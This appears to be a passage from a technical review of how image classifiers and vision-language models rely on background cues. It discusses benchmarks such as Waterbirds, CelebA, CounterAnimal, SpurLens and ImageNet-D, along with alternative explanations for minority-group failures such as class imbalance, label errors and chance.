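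Agarwal and colleagues' dataset, COVAR, provides stronger evidence that their method undercounts the influence of backgrounds. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. This produced 33,000 pictures in which only the background was supposed to change. The ViT-B/16's average accuracy fell by 23.8 points, with almost no change for some classes and losses of over 50 points for others. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* shows that the most frequent predictions often suited the new scene. For railway tracks, they included "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car".

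The method nevertheless attributed only 15.6% of the errors on these pictures to backgrounds. The model misclassified 47.8% of the pictures, so the errors attributed to backgrounds make up 7.5% of all pictures, less than a third of the 23.8-point loss. If the new backgrounds caused the whole loss, the method missed at least two thirds of their effect. If it missed the same proportion on CounterAnimal, backgrounds would explain between 4 and 5 of the 14.5 points there, which is closer to the masking test's result.

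This correction is crude. The editor may have damaged some objects or left traces that confused CLIP, although 41 volunteers rated it 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the objects. COVAR has no version in which the editor redraws an object's own background, so it can't show how much the editing itself lowers accuracy. Its settings are also much stranger than those in CounterAnimal, where every animal was actually photographed in the setting shown.

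Errors in the outlines seem less important. The segmentation model's outlines scored 0.93 out of 1 for overlap with hand-drawn ones, though that was on ImageNet photographs. The importance maps are harder to check, because nobody knows the true cause of each error. The main evidence for them is that hiding the regions they mark as important lowers CLIP's accuracy faster than hiding the regions chosen by other methods.

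COVAR also supports the suspicion that hard photographs may differ in more than their backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues made further versions of the edited pictures by changing one other property at a time, for 396,000 pictures in total. For the same ViT-B/16, accuracy was 52.2% with only the background changed:

| Further change | Accuracy | Share of errors labelled background-driven |
|---|---|---|
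| None | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| Mirrored left to right | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Rotated | 42.6% | 16.0% |
| Upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% |
| Different viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| Smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% |

Changing the viewpoint halved accuracy but did not much change the share of errors labelled background-driven. Some of that loss probably comes from the software that generated the new views. Still, if the animals in CounterAnimal's hard group more often face away from the camera or fly overhead, that alone could lower accuracy considerably. Making the object smaller, by contrast, also doubled the background-driven share. CLIP may rely more on the background when the animal is smaller, so size and background are not fully separate explanations.

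The masking test and the corrected attribution suggest that backgrounds cause roughly a third to just under half of the drop in the CLIP models tested. That is a substantial effect in unedited photographs, but later papers still use the full drop as evidence of background reliance. *SwordBench* interprets it this way, and trains on the easy photographs to test methods for removing the bias on the hard ones. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) reports the difference between the groups as a measure of background bias. If the estimate is right, a method that made CLIP ignore backgrounds completely would still leave a drop of several points. A method could also shrink the drop just by making CLIP better at telling similar species apart.

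## Multimodal models: looking for background cues nobody planted

Waterbirds and UrbanCars come with training sets, so researchers know how often each background appears with each label. They don't know this for CLIP, or for chat models that answer questions about pictures, because developers trained these models on huge collections, largely from the web, that outsiders cannot inspect in full. Nobody planted a correlation in that data for the test, and testers can't tell which groups were rare, so they have to guess which backgrounds a model may have learned to rely on.

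### Waterbirds without the training set

Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested OpenAI's CLIP zero-shot on the Waterbirds test pictures:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP classifies both kinds of bird less accurately on the mismatched background, by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds. The sampling errors of these differences are only about 2 and 0.7 points, so CLIP evidently uses the background even though it was never trained on the Waterbirds training set.

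Whether a forest or a lake misleads CLIP more depends on whether one subtracts the error rates or divides them. A forest background raises the error rate for waterbirds from 11.7% to 29.9%, and a lake background raises the error rate for landbirds from 0.9% to 9.5%. The forest's effect is about twice as large in percentage points (18.2 versus 8.6), but the landbird error rate rises about tenfold, while the waterbird rate rises less than threefold. The class names may matter too, because a caption containing the word "waterbird" could match a lake directly.

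Other models show different asymmetries. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, gave three open chat models a list of the species that count as waterbirds and asked whether the picture contained one. Ranasinghe and colleagues also tested a CLIP that they had trained themselves on a smaller collection, and CLIPpy, a modified version:

| Model | Waterbirds, water | Waterbirds, land | Landbirds, land | Landbirds, water |
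|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained by Ranasinghe and colleagues | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| CLIPpy | 76.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 96.0% | 64.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 99.8% | 77.4% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 70.9% | 39.0% |

LLaVA, like OpenAI's CLIP, loses more accuracy on waterbirds, but Qwen and Llama lose more on landbirds, so the pictures alone don't explain the asymmetry. Some of it probably reflects how readily each model answers "waterbird" in general. LLaVA rarely gives that answer, and it missed 87% of the waterbirds on land.

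The worst-group score also varies with the set-up. For CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network, Rubinstein and colleagues report 72.9%, while *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 44.9%. Different captions could explain much of this gap.

On CelebA, the usual failure, low accuracy on blond men, has almost disappeared. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL whether the person in each photograph had blond hair, it was right for 96.6% of the blond men and 98.3% of the blond women. Its worst group was non-blond women, at 74.8%, compared with 81.7% for non-blond men. It classified many people as blond whom the annotators had labelled non-blond, but in many of these photographs the hair colour is ambiguous even to people. The 7-point difference between non-blond men and women may therefore come as much from the labels as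 from the model.

### How SpurLens finds candidate cues

Waterbirds and CelebA test only the cues that their designers had in mind. SpurLens searches for others in ordinary photographs. For a given object, such as a fire hydrant, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear in pictures of the object, such as a road. Further questions to GPT-4 remove anything that is part of the object or hard to detect.
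2. An object detector, OWLv2, searches every photograph for each candidate cue. The photograph's score is the detector's highest confidence that the cue is present.
3. The program ranks the photographs by this score and takes the top $K$ and the bottom $K$, where $K$ is 50 or 100.
4. The chat model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object is in each photograph.
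5. The program compares the share of "yes" answers at the two ends, and keeps the cue with the largest difference.

It does this once with photographs that contain the object and once with photographs that don't, which gives two gaps:

$$\text{recognition gap}=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{object, cue})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{object, no cue})$$

$$\text{false-report gap}=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{no object, cue})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{no object, no cue})$$

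A "yes" is correct in the first line and wrong in the second. Llama-3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

Hosseini and colleagues first posted their results in March 2025 and later added Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026. Each cell below gives the rate with the cue, then the rate without it, averaged over the classes of COCO (everyday scenes) or a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

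| Model | Recognised, COCO | Recognised, ImageNet | Falsely reported, COCO | Falsely reported, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% / 80.1% | 98.4% / 91.7% | 13.5% / 1.8% | 12.1% / 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% / 86.4% | 97.0% / 83.3% | 6.8% / 0.3% | 18.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% / 80.0% | 90.6% / 72.9% | 18.1% / 3.8% | 9.0% / 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% / 79.6% | 93.0% / 77.3% | 21.8% / 2.7% | 18.4% / 1.0% |
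| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% / 67.6% | 95.7% / 83.8% | 11.2% / 1.4% | 5.2% / 0.2% |

All five models have both gaps on both datasets. The table is unsuitable for ranking the models, as Hosseini and colleagues warn. Qwen3.5 has smaller gaps than Qwen2-VL on COCO but larger ones on ImageNet.

Keeping only the strongest cue also inflates the gaps. Suppose a model recognises an object 90% of the time and none of 20 independent cues has an effect. With 100 photographs at each end, the largest of the 20 gaps would average about 8 points by chance, which is a large part of the 10 to 20 points reported on COCO. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found the signals statistically significant, but the true effects are probably smaller than those in the table. The false-report gaps are more reliable. If a model reports absent objects in 2% of pictures, the same calculation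 gives only about 4 points, compared with measured gaps of 6.5 to 19.2 on COCO.

The detector seems to be a smaller source of error. People checked some of the photographs for the cue and agreed with the detector on 93% of those from COCO and 90% of those from ImageNet. When they labelled the cues by hand for 20 object-cue pairs, the resulting gaps had a correlation of 0.99 with the automatic ones.

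SpurLens can find only the cues that GPT-4 suggests. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the pictures instead. It captions every picture in a collection, extracts the things mentioned, and checks which of them appear more often in a CLIP-type model's top search results than in the whole collection. Searching a set of faces for "good" with the model AIMv2 returned a disproportionate number of smiling faces. Of 15 associations found with the search word "person", 14 had the same direction in a second set of faces. This method finds associations that nobody had proposed, but an over-represented feature is not necessarily an error, because a search has no single correct answer.

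### Reporting objects that are not there

The false-report gap measures mistakes on pictures that lack the object in question, which the earlier group benchmarks could not do. Every Waterbirds picture contains a bird, and the classifier must label it a waterbird or a landbird. A lake with no bird has no correct label, so it belongs to none of the four groups. ImageNet-9 does include pictures without their objects, but its classifiers must still name one of the classes. A chat model asked whether an object is present can answer "no", so a "yes" for a street without that object is a clear mistake.

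An overall error rate can easily hide such mistakes. On COCO, Qwen3.5 falsely reports an object more than 20 times as often when the strongest cue for it is present as when the cue is absent. Yet if 5% of pictures contained that cue, the model would make false reports in only about 0.6% of all pictures without the object.

Hosseini and colleagues also removed the object from photographs by deleting the patches that showed it before the model processed the image. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. These rates are much higher than on ordinary photographs without the object, perhaps because images with missing patches are unfamiliar input, or because the gaps reveal the object's outline. Therefore, only the difference between the two rates is good evidence about the cue.

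When the question named the strongest cue and warned that it didn't prove the object was there, Qwen2-VL's false reports in pictures with the cue fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but its recognition gap grew slightly, from 6.2 to 8.1 points. The warning helped Llama and LLaVA less. The bias seems to begin before the language part of the model. Simple classifiers trained only on the output of an image network had an average recognition gap of about 6 points, close to Qwen2-VL's 6.2.

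*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* uses the same four combinations of object and cue as SpurLens but reports much worse results. Worst-group accuracy was 32.0% for LLaVA-1.6, 46.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 47.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. In three sets of pictures that showed the context without the object, the untreated model falsely reported the object 56–65% of the time.

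Qwen3.5's lowest accuracy across the four COCO combinations in the SpurLens tests was 86.4%, so the choice of pictures must matter a great deal. Some of the unlearning paper's sets contain masked or filled-in images, or examples sorted by a model's mistakes, so the paper's figures are best read as error rates on hard cases.

The paper's method, PURGE, trains the model to keep answering "yes" when the object appears without the cue and makes "yes" less likely when the cue appears without the object. This raised worst-group accuracy to between 59% and 63% and cut false reports to between 12% and 23%. The paper does not claim to have found a single cause of the associations, and training against a shortcut can weaken it without revealing its source.

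### ImageNet-D: generated objects in unexpected scenes

For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to combine 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, producing pictures such as a bench in a swimming pool. They kept only the pictures that four models, three of them versions of CLIP, all misclassified. People then checked that the object was recognisable, which left 3,764 pictures in the background part of the test.

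On those pictures, a CLIP model that was not used to select them scored 20.6%. Zhang and colleagues gave chat models two answers to choose from, the true class and the wrong class that CLIP rated most likely, so guessing would score 50%. LLaVA scored 52.9%, LLaVA-NeXT 68.8%, MiniGPT-4 71.8% and LLaVA-1.5 73.3%. All four models date from 2023 or early 2024.

These low scores come mainly from the selection. Before selection, one of the CLIP models used to choose the images classified 95.8% of the generated background pictures correctly, so strange scenes alone seldom caused it to fail. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs, LLaVA scored 41.4% on the selected photographs, compared with 49.7% on ImageNet-D as a whole, which also includes unusual textures and materials. Because ImageNet-D is a collection of failures, its scores don't estimate how often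 a model fails when an object appears somewhere unexpected.

The grey-background test that Rubinstein and colleagues ran on CounterAnimal gives better evidence that backgrounds contribute to these failures. Greying out the background raised a CLIP model's accuracy on the background pictures from 17.6% to 60.4%, or to 68.0% when the true label guided the choice of region. Any change to the picture would probably produce some of this gain, because the test uses images that similar models had just failed on.

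### Do the pictures just look odd?

Hosseini and colleagues raise a general objection to using Waterbirds with chat models. A bird pasted onto a forest looks unnatural, so a model might fail because it has seen few such pictures rather than because it used the forest as a cue.

The objection is weaker for a gap than for a single score because, as on ImageNet-9, both sets of pictures are composites. CLIPpy's results also show that pasting doesn't have to produce a large gap. Its image network starts from self-supervised training and summarizes a picture by taking each feature's strongest response at any position. Its gaps on the same pasted birds were only 2 and 4 points. Still, a mismatched composite may look stranger than a matching one, and subtracting one score from the other wouldn't remove that difference.

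SpurLens still found gaps in unedited photographs, which avoid the problem. But a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or darker than one on a street, just as the animals in CounterAnimal's hard photographs may be harder to see. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, kept the photograph fixed and changed the question. In a baseball scene, they asked about a vehicle in the picture instead of a baseball bat. In other photographs, they asked about absent objects that would suit the scene. Four models, including GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100 on the original 50 questions but between 58 and 61 on the new ones, where random answers would score about 50.

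Li and colleagues attribute the drop purely to the conflict between object and scene, but they chose the new questions by hand, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may simply be harder to see than the bat. Their larger test, with 2,000 questions about COCO photographs, has a similar weakness because when it asks about an object that is present, that object comes from the smaller half of those in the picture. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on this test and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6. GPT-5 had helped choose the questions by predicting, from a list of the larger objects, which other objects would be unexpected.

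*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) edits objects into natural photographs, varying how well each object suits the scene. Several models named objects better in suitable scenes, and unsuitable scenes interfered with their naming. A suitable scene also helped when the researchers obscured the object with noise.

*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in April 2026. Each of its 124 generated scenes contains one object that doesn't belong there and lacks one that does. But the researchers varied the pressure through the question, which could begin with a claim that the user was certain the object was absent, so the test mostly measures resistance to misleading text. When shown a close-up of the out-of-place object and asked a neutral question, an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, still missed the object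 32% of the time. The model would evidently still miss some out-of-place objects even if it ignored the wider scene.

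## What besides a misleading cue can make a minority group fail

A model can miss an out-of-place object for reasons unrelated to the scene, and a minority group can score badly for reasons unrelated to the cue it was designed to test. The worst-group score can't identify the cause by itself. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula that shows why. For a simple classifier on top of a network's features, they write the worst group's error rate as

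$$E_{\mathrm{wg}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-c}{2}\right)$$

where $s$ measures reliance on differences between backgrounds, $c$ measures reliance on differences between classes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. In groups where the background helps, $s$ has the opposite sign. With $s=1$ and $c=2$, the worst group's error rate is 31%. It is also 31% with $s=0$ and $c=1$, where the classifier ignores the background but is poor at recognising birds. The matching groups tell these cases apart, since their error rate is 7% in the first and 31% in the second.

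If only the minority groups do badly, general weakness is an unlikely explanation. At least seven others remain, and several can apply at once.

### Too few examples

A network with enough parameters can fit a rare training image by memorizing details that no other image shares, such as a particular twig. This doesn't help it with new images from the same group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested whether larger models are more prone to this. They gave every group the same total weight in training and varied the size of the model:

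| Dataset | Model | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest ResNet-10 | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | ResNet-10s wide enough to fit every image | 100% | Under 40% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | Enough random features to fit every image | 100% | 57.6% at best |

The Waterbirds models were simple classifiers fitted to random combinations of a ResNet-18's features, rather than whole trained networks. Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets, so a test of average accuracy alone would have favoured the larger models. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a simpler kind of model, using a spurious feature can reduce the loss on test data that resemble the training data.

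Sagawa and colleagues explain their result with a model that has core, spurious and noise features. A simplified version can be worked out by hand. Of 1,000 training images, 950 have a matching background and 50 don't. The bird cue points to the correct label for 90% of the images in each group. Each image also has a private feature that no other image has. The classifier adds up the weighted features, and every training image must reach a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Of all the classifiers that achieve this, training arrives at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights:

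| Training set | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Accuracy on new matching images | Accuracy on new mismatched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 matching, 50 mismatched | 0.32 | 0.67 | 100% | 0% |
| 50 matching, 50 mismatched | 0.79 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 950 and 50, background cue removed | 0.80 | – | 90% | 90% |

All three classifiers fit every training image. In the first, a mismatched image gets −0.67 from the background and at most +0.32 from the bird, so its private feature has to supply the rest of the required score of 1. A new image has a private feature the classifier has never seen, so the background determines the answer. Using the background keeps the weights small because only 50 images contradict the main cue, compared with 100 if the classifier used only the bird. Giving the 50 images more weight in the loss would change nothing, since every image must already reach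 a score of 1.

The third row corresponds to an experiment on synthetic data in which Sagawa and colleagues replaced the misleading cue with noise. Larger models no longer did worse on the worst group, so memorization was harmful only in combination with the cue and is only partly a rival explanation. But the synthetic groups differed only in that cue. In natural photographs, a rare group may look different in other ways, and then a shortage of examples could do harm by itself.

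The second row is for discarding majority images until all groups are equally small. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training set, yet a large network's worst-group accuracy rose to 84.9%, about 10 points above the best small network trained on the full set. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a similar benefit for a linear classifier when extreme feature values are fairly common. Discarding majority images doesn't add any minority images, so an improvement shows that the shortage of minority images wasn't the only problem.

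The toy model assumes that the bird cue is unreliable. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two mechanisms that lead classifiers to use the background even when the core feature is enough to classify every object correctly.

One comes from the geometry of the data. Fitting more images takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger collection contains more difficult images. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the background for the majority and the core feature for the few images left over. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the images. If the background feature is +1 or −1, its weight $w$ satisfies

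$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

At $r=0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Swapping the background then lowers an image's score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a correct answer with a score of 1 into a wrong one. At $r=1$, the weight is at most zero.

The other mechanism comes from training in small steps. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of the images and both cues are equally strong. The first step adds 0.9 (0.95 − 0.05) to the background's weight for every 1.0 it adds to the core feature's weight. Even when the ideal solution doesn't use the background, the background's relative influence fades only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so halving it could mean training for a million steps instead of a thousand.

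Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this second mechanism with a control. They made two copies of every training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that conflicted with it. They then created an unbalanced set by duplicating the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The balanced and unbalanced sets contain the same distinct images, so neither is short of minority examples. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the spurious feature than those trained on the balanced set, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs.

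### A rare class

A network trained mostly on landbirds will tend to answer "landbird" when it is unsure, so waterbirds can do badly on any background. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate this from the effect of a cue by writing the probability of a label $y$ as a product of three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\mathrm{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\mathrm{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\mathrm{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\mathrm{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

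Here $x_{\mathrm{core}}$ is the object's appearance and $a$ is an attribute such as the background. The first factor is the evidence from the object, which should be the same in training and testing. A spurious correlation distorts the second factor, and a rare class distorts the third. The taxonomy also includes attributes that are rare in training and attributes that are missing from it.

By their classification, Waterbirds has a spurious correlation, a rare class and a rare attribute. For a bird that could be either kind, the group counts favour "landbird" by 3.3 to 1 when the background is ignored. A land background multiplies these odds by 19, to 62 to 1, and a water background reverses them, to 5.7 to 1 in favour of "waterbird". The background affects the odds much more than the class sizes do, but the class sizes explain why waterbirds on land are at a greater disadvantage than landbirds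 on water.

Yang and colleagues trained 20 methods on 12 datasets. Some of the methods use no group labels and sample the classes equally often, which leaves the link between cue and label in place. MetaShift, in the last row, is a set of cat and dog photographs.

| Dataset | Problems in the training set | ERM, worst group | Classes sampled equally, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, rare class | 57.6% | 74.1% |
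| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, rare class, rare attribute | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation only | 82.1% | 81.0% |

Balancing the classes helped a lot on CelebA, where the imbalance is larger, but the changes on Waterbirds and MetaShift were within the variation between runs. Class imbalance therefore seems to be a serious alternative explanation for the minority group's failure on CelebA, but a weak one on Waterbirds. As with the threshold change that Wei and colleagues tried, though, the CelebA gain doesn't rule out that the network used gender.

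Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of images assigned to a class that actually belong to it.

Idrissi and colleagues provide a sharper test on Waterbirds, where they discarded training images in two ways. One made the classes equal in size, and the other made all four groups equal. The counts for equal classes are averages, since the selection was random:

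| Training set | Mismatched images | Matching images | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 240 | 4,555 | 85.5% |
| Equal classes | About 112 | About 2,114 | 82.4% |
| Equal groups | 112 | 112 | 89.1% |

The last two training sets both have balanced classes and about the same number of mismatched images. The larger one adds about 2,000 matching images, and its worst-group accuracy is almost 7 points lower. Reliance on the background can explain this drop, because the background predicts the class in all the extra images. A rare class or a shortage of mismatched images can't explain it, since the two sets are nearly the same in both respects.

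The equal-groups score also slightly exceeds the 87.1% that group DRO reached in the same study with all 4,795 images. Idrissi and colleagues conclude from this and similar results that simple balancing rivals more complicated methods. The clearest exception was a text dataset in which the cue appears in only a small share of the examples. There, group DRO beat the best balancing method by 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues also ask whether the benchmarks are too easy, given that 224 images and a pretrained network are enough to reach the equal-groups score.

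### Harder objects or a different mix

"Waterbirds on land" includes gulls, ducks and albatrosses. The group has only 56 training images, so some species may appear in them once or never. If the test birds are harder to recognise, or are a different mix of species, accuracy can fall even if the background's effect stays the same.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this by changing which birds make up the group. In their version, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, in testing. They also corrected some wrong labels, which makes two comparisons possible:

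| Version of Waterbirds | Group DRO, worst group | Method of Jo and colleagues, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, original mix | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Corrected labels, original mix | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Corrected labels, different species | 91.7% | 93.7% |

The change of species seems to make the task easier than in the first row, so the fair comparison is with the second row, against which group DRO loses 2.4 points. The loss is probably small because the training data still included plenty of seabirds on water. The paper's own method does slightly better. It trains on small changes to each image's internal features, chosen to make classification harder, and allows larger changes in smaller groups.

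On CelebA, the effect was much larger. Among blond men, Jo and colleagues kept only those without glasses for training and only those with glasses for testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. This split also creates a new misleading cue, because every man with glasses in the altered training set is non-blond. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the lower score is likely to be noisy. The experiment shows that a good worst-group score may not carry over to other members of the same group, but the drop could come from unfamiliar faces, a shortcut based on glasses, or both.

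A flip rate rules out differences between objects as the cause of a failure. It is easy to measure on Waterbirds because the dataset includes the exact bird outlines that Roder and Schweighofer mention, so anyone can paste each test bird onto both land and water. Natural photographs such as those in CounterAnimal don't allow this.

### Wrong labels

Some birds in Waterbirds are mislabeled. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found landbirds labeled "waterbird" and attributed the errors to similar species names. Jo and colleagues name three mislabeled species, the Western Wood-Pewee, Eastern Towhee and Western Meadowlark. All three names contain "tern", and *Just Train Twice* lists terns as seabirds, so a program that searched the names for "tern" would have made exactly these mistakes.

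The errors still appear in the species table of *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), which lists all three as waterbirds but correctly lists the Green-tailed Towhee as a landbird.

The test set has about 29 photographs per species, so the three mislabeled species make up about 87 of the 1,284 test waterbirds and about 43 of the 642 on land. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% on waterbirds on land. Networks can score higher by learning the three species as exceptions, since the training set has the same labeling errors.

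The measured effect is less certain. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 60% to 80.8% after they corrected the dataset. But they took the 60% from the 2019 group DRO paper and got the 80.8% from their own training run, after also removing some images with a different flaw. Idrissi and colleagues' ERM score of 85.5% on the uncorrected dataset shows that different training settings could explain the whole increase. Group DRO scored 89.3% on the corrected version, slightly below the 91.4% reported in 2019 for the original.

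The 3.5-point gain that Jo and colleagues found for group DRO is a more plausible estimate, but it may not come from a perfectly controlled comparison either. Their original-label scores for group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA are identical to those in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, so both papers may have taken these scores from earlier work.

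ImageNet has similar problems. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) checked its wildlife photographs and found error rates of 15.5% in classes for a single species and 9.2% in broader ones. In the "kit fox" class, 92% of the images are young foxes of other species, because "kit" also means a young fox. Some labelling errors correlate with the background. In one class, almost all of 48 mislabelled photographs show domestic ferrets inside houses. A classifier may fail on that class's indoor photographs because the animals in them belong to another species.

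Correcting the test labels and rescoring the same trained network would show how much of a low score comes from mislabeled test images. Retraining on corrected labels would then show how much the label errors had affected what the network learned. In Waterbirds, the network's mistakes should be concentrated in the three species. A network that ignored the background would make these mistakes on both water and land backgrounds, so they would lower its accuracy on both groups of waterbirds without creating a gap between them.

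### Traces of pasting

The other flaw that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found is that some of the background photographs used to make Waterbirds already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" may show both a landbird and a waterbird. They removed such pictures by hand. Lakes and oceans are more likely than bamboo forests to contain waterbirds, so the flaw probably affects landbirds on water most. A network that classifies such a picture as "waterbird" because of a real gull in the background would then appear to be relying on the water.

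Rough edges and inconsistent lighting occur in all four groups, so they can create a gap only if some combinations of bird and background make them more visible. A pale rim around a gull might be hard to see against a bright sea but stand out against dark leaves.

A tester can check this by pasting each bird onto two new backgrounds, one of the same type as the original and one of the other type. The same-type image is a control, like the same-class composites in ImageNet-9.

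The control also makes improvements easier to interpret. MaskTune, the method of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, hides the parts of each training image that a network relied on most and then trains it for one more pass. On ImageNet-9, it raised accuracy by 3.0 points on random backgrounds, from 75.6% to 78.6%, and by 1.3 points on same-class backgrounds. Only about 1.7 points of the improvement on random backgrounds therefore reflect a smaller gap between the two, and the rest may just mean that the network handles composite images better.

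### A second cue that nobody labelled

The designers of UrbanCars planted its second cue. In other datasets, a second cue may be something that nobody would think to label.

Nagarajan and colleagues found an extreme case with photographs of cats and dogs. They gave most of the training images a bluish tint and a minority a greenish one, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they made all the test images greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by 20 points or more. They traced the failure to a correlation, invisible to people, between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, rather than to the rarity of greenish images in training. Measuring accuracy for each combination of animal and tint would reveal the lower accuracy on greenish images, but not its cause.

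Other hidden cues are easy to understand once found. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) searched ImageNet for attributes that make a large difference to CLIP's accuracy within a class. For pacifiers, one such attribute was a baby's face. Pacifiers without babies are probably more common on tables and shop shelves, so someone who sorted the photographs by background could easily mistake the effect of a missing face for an effect of the background.

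Nobody can list every possible cue, but a flip rate doesn't require a full list, because only the named cue changes. The rate doesn't show which part of the background matters, since a lake may differ from a forest in brightness as well as content. Separating the two effects would take further swaps, for example between bright and dark lakes.

### Chance

Even if none of these problems exists, a small group can score badly because it happened to get difficult photographs. If a group has $n$ images and a measured accuracy of $p$, the usual 95% margin of error is

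$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margins, in percentage points, are considerable for the groups in common use:

| Group | Images | Margin at 60% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land, test | 642 | ±3.8 | ±2.3 |
| Waterbirds on land, validation | 133 | ±8.3 | ±5.1 |
| Blond men in CelebA, test | 180 | ±7.2 | ±4.4 |

The validation group has only 133 images because, as *ExMap* (2024) explains, the Waterbirds validation set is only 20% of the original CUB training set. Developers use these images to choose between training runs, so when runs differ by a few points, they may pick one that scored higher by chance instead of the better one.

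Taking the minimum adds a bias. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups, and each group has 133 images. Every measured accuracy then has a standard error of 2.6 points. The lowest of four such scores is on average about 1.03 standard errors below the true value, so the worst-group score would average 87.3%, although no group is really worse than another. With more groups, the minimum falls further:

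| Number of equally good groups | Average worst-group score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% |
| 4 | 87.3% |
| 8 | 86.3% |
| 25 | 84.9% |

This bias nearly disappears when one group is much worse than the rest, because that group then almost always has the lowest measured accuracy. So the bias can't explain a worst-group accuracy of 60% when the other groups are above 90%. It matters more for the best methods, which have similar accuracy across groups, and for benchmarks with many groups.

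*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) weights its average accuracy by each group's share of the training data because accuracy on small groups is uncertain, but the worst-group score still depends entirely on one group.

Accuracy also varies between training runs. Yang and colleagues trained ERM on Waterbirds with three random seeds and found a standard deviation of 4.7 points in worst-group accuracy. More test images would make each score more precise but would not reduce the variation between runs. To rule out chance, a tester needs new images and several training runs, and should check whether the same group has the lowest accuracy each time.

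### Patterns and tests

If a classifier relies on the background, its accuracy should fall when only the type of background changes. The other explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Test that separates it from background reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | High accuracy on the group's training images but low accuracy on new ones | Discard majority images and keep the minority ones. Accuracy should not improve if their shortage is the whole problem |
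| Rare class | Low accuracy for that class on every background | Balance the classes and leave the link between background and label unchanged |
| Harder objects or a different mix | The same objects cause errors on any background | Paste the same objects onto both types of background |
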